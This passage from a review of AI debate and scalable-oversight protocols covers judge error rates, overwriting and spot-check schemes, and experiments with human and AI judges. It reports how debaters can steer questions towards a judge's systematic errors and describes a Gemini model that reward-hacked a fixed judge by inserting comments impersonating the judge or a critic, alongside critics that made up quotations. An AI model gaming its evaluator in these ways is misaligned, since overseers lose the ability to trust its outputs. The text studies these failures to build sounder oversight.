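| Chain of 99 steps | 99 | 1 | 1% |
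| Chain of a million steps | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |

The tolerance for wrong answers falls quickly with depth. A majority that tolerates 16 wrong answers in 99 tolerates only about one in 200 after three splits, because the challenger can concentrate its changes on the branches that matter. Once the judge's own mistakes use up half of that tolerance, ε can be no more than about 0.25%.

If the judge believes that 91 is prime, a proponent who says that there are at least 26 primes up to 100 now loses, because the challenger overwrites the answer about 91. A proponent who says that there are fewer than 30 wins even with ε = 2%, because the judge counts 26 and the challenger can add only two more. Nobody can win with the exact count of 25, since a single changed answer makes it wrong.

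A true claim can therefore lose under this rule. If 53 of the 99 papers support it, the challenger can bring the number down to 49. The opposite claim, that most papers don't support it, would lose as well. Developers could run both debates and treat two losses as a sign that the question is too close to call.

### Which questions count

These examples measured ε over the leaves of one argument. Irving defines it over a distribution of questions, μ, and points out that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies μ. One candidate is the *natural* distribution, such as the questions people normally face. The other is the *induced* distribution, the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

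The two can differ enormously. Suppose that one rare kind of question makes up 1% of ordinary questions. The judge is wrong about 90% of these and 0.1% of all others, which gives an average error of 1%. The error rate in debates then depends on how often the debaters steer towards the rare kind:

| Share of leaves of the rare kind | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|
| 1%, as in ordinary life | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
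| 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 89% |

More generally, if no question is more than k times as common in debates as in ordinary life, an error rate of ε in ordinary life becomes at most kε in debates. This bound is useful if k is 3, but not if k is 99, as in the last row.

Neither distribution makes the overwriting rule work well in this example. If μ consists of ordinary questions and ε is 1%, the challenger may overwrite the answers to all questions of the rare kind. An honest challenger can then correct all the judge's mistakes, whichever questions the debate reaches. But a dishonest challenger can defeat every true claim that rests on such questions, so the protocol is safe but useless for this subject.

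If μ consists of the questions that arise in debates, the same ε lets the challenger overwrite only 1% of the leaves. The judge is wrong about 89% of the leaves, so false claims can easily win. The rule doesn't work when the judge is usually wrong about the questions that arise, because raising ε to 89% to cover the mistakes would also let the challenger defeat almost any argument.

Irving notes that developers can observe the induced distribution by recording which questions their trained debaters put to the judge, though they may not know the natural distribution. For both distributions, the claim that the judge errs on at most a share ε of questions is still an assumption. The induced distribution also changes during training, so an error rate measured earlier in training may describe questions that the debaters have since learned to avoid.

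There are good reasons to expect the shift to go in the wrong direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in AI-written safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. UK AISI worries similarly that, in the worst case, a sufficiently advanced system could control where the failures that remain after training occur, whereas standard learning theory treats them as randomly distributed.

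### Using a saved copy to choose the answers

Even with a suitable μ, the challenger can't write down its set. For questions of 1,000 bits, a complete list would need more than 10^300 entries. Irving's solution uses a saved copy of the challenger, as in cross-examination. The proponent and challenger are Alice and Bob, and the copy is called Cliff:

1. The debate starts with a question, and the protocol saves a copy of Bob.
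2. To find out whether a leaf is in the set, the protocol asks Cliff. It resets Cliff after each answer, so Cliff can't adapt to earlier ones.
3. The protocol draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many of them.
4. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob may choose the answer to any leaf that Cliff rejects.

Alice and Bob can both predict what Cliff will do, so Alice can plan an argument around the rejected questions. For the check in step 3, about 1,600 questions are enough to tell a copy that rejects 1% of them from one that rejects 2%, with a 5% chance of error either way. Nobody has to know the right answers, because the protocol counts only how often Cliff says "reject".

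Cliff has to decide before Alice writes her argument. To protect the judge, an honest Cliff must therefore recognise any leaf that the judge would get wrong in any argument she might write, and still stay within the limit. Irving concedes that this could be very hard.

He suggests that the protocol might build Cliff up gradually as the debate descends the tree, but doesn't know how. Dividing the allowed rejections among branches isn't enough, because different parts of the tree can contain overlapping questions. Suppose the limit is 100 rejections, and each of ten branches receives ten. If all ten branches depend on whether the same dataset is reliable, a copy working on one branch may reject that question while a copy on another accepts it. Or the challenger may have to use ten rejections on a single mistake.

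Another gap is that a real AI system has limited computing power, so it can only choose sets that it can describe efficiently, and the judge's mistakes may not form such a set. This might be harmless if the proponent, as a copy of the same model, can't find those mistakes either. Irving thought that something meaningful could still be proved for limited debaters, "but not with confidence". UK AISI's list of research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes an open question about combining the idea with prover-estimator debate, so that the estimator could block questions that exploit human bias.

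Training would reward a challenger for rejecting the answers the proponent's argument depends on most, whether or not the judge is wrong about them. Those rejections would therefore be a poor guide to the judge's biases.

### Can anyone know ε?

The researcher Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment on Irving's post. The first was that experiments can't establish ε, because many of the questions people would have to judge have no known answers to compare theirs with.

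Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. If they also know μ, which is hard, they can compare these answers with the ordinary judge's. The comparison would reveal careless mistakes and gaps in knowledge, but not errors that both groups make. If judges err on 5% of questions and the careful team repeats two fifths of those errors, the comparison reveals an error rate of only 3%. Shared errors could be a large part of the total, since UK AISI's problem list describes human biases as highly correlated across judges and over time.

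Irving's other reply was to choose ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe. Developers would raise it until the protocol stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". The resulting ε may give less protection than the judge needs.

Dai's second objection was that few answers matter in any one debate. Suppose the judge is a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, and μ gives equal weight to all programs of a certain size. Only a tiny share of these programs are relevant to the one being debated, so the challenger can overwrite all the relevant answers. The proponent then loses unless it can prove its claim without the oracle.

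The same happens with ordinary questions. If μ covers a billion equally likely questions and ε is 1%, the challenger may overwrite ten million answers. That is more than ten times the 970,299 leaves in the entire tree of papers, so the challenger can overwrite every leaf, and a comfortable majority is no better than a chain.

Dai asked whether the challenger gets to choose its set after seeing the main question. Irving's reply didn't address this, but in the version with Cliff, the challenger does see the question first. Making the challenger choose before seeing the question would help somewhat, because a dishonest challenger would need one set for all debates and could spoil only some of them, while an honest challenger with unlimited computing power could still list every mistake the judge makes. For a real AI system, though, this would make Cliff's task even harder.

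Dai had raised a broader concern in a comment on the online version of UK AISI's safety case, which was that debates might lead judges to unfamiliar questions, gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. People deal with radically new questions through philosophy, which is slow, and a judge who has never considered a type of question may give a confused answer. The safety case's approach is to keep the questions after training similar to those in training, and to continue training during use. Dai replied that the problem can arise while the debaters are still being trained.

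Irving hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from familiar questions. He compared this to Newtonian physics, whose limits began to show long before anyone had a better theory. A debate might show that a question lies outside the range in which people's methods have been tested, even if it can't establish the answer. Such a protocol would limit what people could use AI systems for, and Irving accepted that it won't be competitive if the most important questions all lie outside that range.

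### Spot checks without a challenger

Chen and colleagues avoid choosing between natural and induced questions by fixing the computation in advance. The computation must be robust, meaning that changing up to a share ε of its own answers never changes the output. There is no challenger to influence the checks or overwrite anything.

Their simplest protocol has a single AI system, the prover, and works as follows:

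1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the judge, along with the answer.
2. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the record matches the fingerprint and leads to the output "yes".
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the judge.
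5. The verifier rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claim is false, more than a share ε of the recorded answers must be false, because fewer wouldn't have changed the output. All the checks miss them with probability at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < 1/e² ≈ 13.5%.

For ε = 1%, this takes 200 questions to the judge, however long the computation is. With 459 questions, the chance of missing the lies falls below 1%.

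Chen and colleagues also give versions that don't rely on cryptography. The figures below leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The error probability is 2^(−σ), and d is the number of levels of questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

| Version | Prover's computing power | Questions to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without cryptography, all questions fixed at the start | Unlimited | σ/ε |
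| Without cryptography, questions depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | σ · d/ε |
| With cryptography, either kind of question | Realistic | 1/ε |

A fourth protocol asks the judge only one question and does not require robust arguments, but the judge's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. This may suit a database, which people can convert into that form, though there is no reason to expect human judgment to follow such a polynomial.

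Without an opponent, developers don't have to assume that two systems are equally able, that one of them has an incentive to tell the truth, or that the two won't collude.

Fixing the computation requires people to already have a full description of it. They could specify a literature review this way, but not ask for the best argument that a new drug is safe. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do. A fixed computation stops the prover from filling an argument with leaves that the judge gets wrong, but it doesn't ensure that the judge is good at the questions in the computation.

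The prover also has to answer every leaf. For the tree of papers, that means 970,299 answers, and the judge needs about 590 checks to catch a false claim with 95% probability. The protocol of Li and colleagues needs about 190 checks because its weighted draws skip leaves that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

### When the spot checks are wrong

Robustness allows the prover to be wrong about a few answers, but the verifier does not tolerate errors by the judge. Chen and colleagues treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, so the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. If the judge erred at random on 1% of answers, a verifier making 200 checks would reject 87% of true claims. As with any random checks, the verifier could fix this by counting mismatches instead of rejecting at the first, or by rechecking them, but the published protocols do neither.

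Systematic errors have a different effect. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, and the judge is always wrong about the same 8. A prover that copies the judge's answers passes every check, and the output is still right, because supporting papers would still be a majority with up to 16 wrong answers. The spot checks therefore don't have to be correct, as long as they are consistent and the judge's mistakes stay within that margin.

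Those mistakes use up half of it. The prover may now lie about only eight more papers before the output could change, so the verifier needs 25 checks instead of 13. A prover that tells the truth about all 99 papers would disagree with the judge on 8% of them, so it would pass all 25 checks only 12% of the time. As in doubly-efficient debate, the system has to predict and repeat the judge's mistakes.

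The definition of robustness is also strict when one answer affects later questions. If the judge wrongly excludes a study at the start of a review, the later questions about that study are never asked. Chen and colleagues count this as one changed answer, but they still require the final output to stay the same despite all its later effects.

They suggest adding robustness by taking majority votes over several people or wordings. This helps against scattered errors, but it doesn't raise the share of wrong answers that a chain can survive when errors may fall anywhere, including all on one step. A chain of 99 steps with one question each fails if one answer is wrong, or about 1%. With 101 versions of each question, there are 9,999 answers, but 51 wrong ones on the same step, or about 0.5% of the total, are enough to break the chain. Wrong answers concentrate on one step in this way when a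 systematic error survives rewording.

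## How human and AI judges err in experiments

Each protocol works only if the judge's errors have a certain property, such as being random, rare or hard for a debater to predict. Experiments since 2025 have tested both people and AI models as judges. In most of these experiments, the judge decides whether a whole answer is right, which is usually harder than deciding a leaf, so the measured error rates are probably higher than they would be in a full protocol. The experiments are more useful for showing what kinds of errors judges make.

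### People with firm beliefs

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In 448 debates, a judge first said whether a factual claim about the disease was true, then spent three rounds questioning two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers. In another 448 sessions, the judge heard only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

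Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Judges' confidence in their first answer seems to have mattered more than their group. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 62% corrected it if their confidence was below 40%, but only 33% did so if it was above 70%. Debate therefore corrected a smaller share of the confident mistakes, which judges are likely to repeat.

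One persuasive system can easily steer people. When the single adviser wrongly contradicted a judge who was right, the judge gave up the right answer in 51% of sessions. In debates, judges who started out right changed their minds only 12% to 20% of the time, depending on their confidence.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people in five conditions and questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Someone who believes this will tend to be wrong about US policy on such aircraft in the 1970s, and about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. One false belief thus produces systematic errors across a group of related questions.

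Before the debate, judges chose the true statement from a pair only 41.3% of the time, worse than guessing. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose correctly 57.6% of the time. A single adviser produced no improvement. Debate can therefore correct some systematic errors, but these judges still made many mistakes.

Judges' confidence was a weak predictor of whether their verdicts were correct. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. But they would have scored better after debates, about 0.21, if they had always stated 70% confidence, roughly their average accuracy.

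In the study by Carro and colleagues, verdicts given with more confidence were right more often. In a pool of judges who had read debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. A protocol that treated the others as abstentions would discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts, and a quarter of those it kept would still be wrong.

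### Research that confirms a mistake

Checking a wrong answer can also make people more confident in it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions from the model.

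GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

The participants' explanations show how this happened. Many found nothing that clearly contradicted the AI and took this as support for its answer. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The suggestions didn't help much, partly because, in the experts' judgment, only 39% of those for wrongly answered questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

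This experiment had no opposing debater, who might have pointed out the missing evidence. An earlier experiment by the same team included short arguments for both sides. Among its 192 participants, those who could only chat with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

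Recchia and colleagues found some evidence that people tend to err on the same questions. They used a statistical model to estimate how much the probability participants gave to the right answer varied between people and between questions. On a log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.29 between people and 0.85 between questions, so the question accounted for over eight times as much variance as the person answering it.

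Kohli estimated the dependence between people directly, using a collection of short texts that 100 people had labelled, for example by saying whether one sentence follows from another. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the texts, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16.

This estimate is probably too optimistic for debate. Kohli took the majority label of the 100 people as the correct answer, so the estimate leaves out mistakes that most of them share, and those are the mistakes a debater would most want to exploit.

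In the study by Carro and colleagues, combining the votes of people who had read debates improved accuracy modestly. Individuals were right 61.3% of the time and the majority of a small group 62.5% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the group's accuracy to 65.3%. A majority of three judges with the same individual accuracy and fully independent errors would be right 67% of the time. The sample is too small to tell whether shared errors caused the shortfall.

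None of these studies reports how often the same person would change a verdict if asked again without new information. We therefore can't say how much of the human error is random, although most of the calculations about repeated votes assume random error.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

The evidence about AI judges is clearer because researchers can put thousands of questions to the same models. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

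Better models don't necessarily make more independent judges. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of responses. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, voting appears to have made verdicts worse, since the majority vote was right 68% of the time while the judges averaged 71%.

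*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors. It found a higher correlation between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation within one provider (0.40) as across providers (0.42). Choosing judges from different companies therefore does not reliably produce independent votes.

The correlation between a frontier model and a weaker open model was only 0.07, and adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The added votes were more independent but less accurate. The majority of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on their own. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small language models judged whether answers were correct, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by just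 0.06 percentage points.

Judges can disagree often and still make many of the same errors. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 68% of the sentence pairs but were worth only about two independent votes. An AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, but that alone doesn't show that its members erred independently.

Discussion can make judges' answers more dependent on each other. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. Each panel consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to start from a false belief. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven with different models and assigned personalities, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. It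 isn't clear whether the models or the personalities made the difference.

### Debate doesn't help every AI judge

Carro and colleagues also had single AI models read the debates that had helped people. The results varied widely:

| AI judge, without an assigned belief | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
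| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew much of the material, so they had less to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it. A judge's error rate without a debate is therefore a poor estimate of its error rate after reading one.

Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether debate helps. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a second instance of the same model acted as a critic and said whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no private information to reveal.

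Debate helped in three combinations, raising the judge's score by about 14 to 16 percentage points over hearing only the proposer. These figures are for the main instructions and a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the gain came from judges accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as without debate. Their errors thus came partly from a tendency to agree with whoever had proposed the answer, a systematic error that an independent critic can reduce.

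In the other two combinations, debate made no measurable difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. It summarised the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis because they studied only five combinations.

In the experiment, later rebuttals also added almost nothing beyond the critic's first message. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiment, says rebuttals may still be useful in training.

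### Finding a known flaw

A judge at a leaf has to recognise a flaw when it is there. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected solutions in which experts had marked the errors. Some errors came from AI models that had failed on their own, and others had been planted. The judge had to say whether a solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. The table gives the share of flaws that human experts and the best AI model identified correctly:

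| Material | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, one clinician | 34% | 80% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence, majority of three clinicians | 85% | 82% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 59% | 82% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments about code that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 26% | 40% |

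The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The human figures vary partly because a single clinician read long answers that the researchers had selected for difficulty, while the surgeons read one sentence at a time. Splitting an argument into small pieces may make errors easier to find, as debate is meant to do, but this comparison can't prove it because the questions and the number of experts differed.

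Recchia and colleagues tested models on 191 solutions to difficult science questions in which experts had planted flaws. The best model named the first error in 69% of them. Even when o3 was shown the correct solution alongside the flawed one, its description of the error matched the experts' 79% of the time. Some of the apparent misses are therefore disagreements about where an argument first goes wrong.

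The last row of the table is the most worrying for debate because both experts and models tend to overlook a bad step in an argument when its conclusion is true. A judge who accepts a subclaim because its conclusion sounds right will often be correct on ordinary questions, but a debater could supply a false subclaim that sounds just as plausible.

An honest debater can point out the flaw in an opponent's argument, but the judge may still choose the wrong side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates in which an AI judge had done so. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. In six of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had exploited the ambiguity.

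Human judges sometimes miss things. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) lists inattention as a cause of 25 wrong verdicts in debates, though most errors came from the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. Inattention is the most plausible random error in these studies, because a second reader might notice what the first one missed. But it is not always random. In two of the 24 debates with an AI judge, the dishonest debater encouraged an inattentive judge to consider only part of the question.

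### Training against a fixed judge

Unlike the experiments described so far, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained the debaters to win against the judge they faced. Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a judge that never changed. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

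When the model had no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. For example, it learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights didn't change during training, so its error rate depended on what the model had learned to show it.

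Each solution's reward was the average of eight separate verdicts from the judge, which would have removed most of the judge's errors if they had been random. The model still learned to exploit the judge, which is strong evidence that the errors were systematic and that the model could steer them.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

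This worked only with a limit on the critic's length. In early runs without one, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long criticism. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. AI judges also have other biases unrelated to content. All nine of Kohli's judges favoured whichever response came first, even though their instructions warned against it.

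The judge was easier to fool when the researchers weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. The critic then often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the criticism restored much of the lost accuracy. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference, as Elasky and colleagues also found for models without debate training. Rebuttals may therefore matter mainly when a critic has learned to make false claims that the judge can't check alone.

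The researchers also trained a critic to convince the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned very slowly, although the model could learn to recognise correct solutions when it acted as the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Either fault would be a problem for any protocol in which the honest side wins by showing the judge the truth. Early runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

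*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that training removes the mistakes human reviewers notice and leaves the rest. The Gemini experiment measured a similar effect with an AI judge on mathematics problems. None of the studies here tested the prediction for human reviewers by training debaters against human judges and then measuring how the judges' errors changed.

### The test of prover-estimator debate

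Guan and Hou tried to train both sides of the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover claimed that one option was correct. Both it and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as judges, and a majority vote over several checks decided each leaf.

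In each of up to 100 training rounds, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' answers. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth round. Neither improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In one sample debate, the leaf wasn't directly related to the subclaim it was supposed to support, and every estimate was close to 50%.

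Guan and Hou compare the results with four assumptions of the theory:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | They fluctuated without consistent improvement |
| The argument splits into stable subclaims | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they came from |
| Each side learns a good response to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its reward stayed near or below zero |
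| The judge is reliable at the leaves | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach. The experiment is too limited to establish this. The prover hardly changed, and they themselves name the small models and shallow trees as likely causes, so the results can't show whether the rewards favour honesty or deception. They also didn't measure obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

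The protocol provides only the judges' answer to the final leaf, but the estimator also learned from their answers to the subclaims along the way. Its failure despite this help suggests that the incoherent subclaims and noisy verdicts were already serious obstacles. Guan and Hou recommend fixing these two problems first, starting with leaves whose answers a program can verify.

The judges in this experiment decided leaves, but Guan and Hou give no error rate for them, and the prover had hardly learned to choose its leaves. The Gemini experiment trained its debaters successfully, but its judge evaluated complete solutions. None of the studies here measured how often a judge is wrong about the leaves that trained debaters choose, the error rate on which the protocols' guarantees depend.
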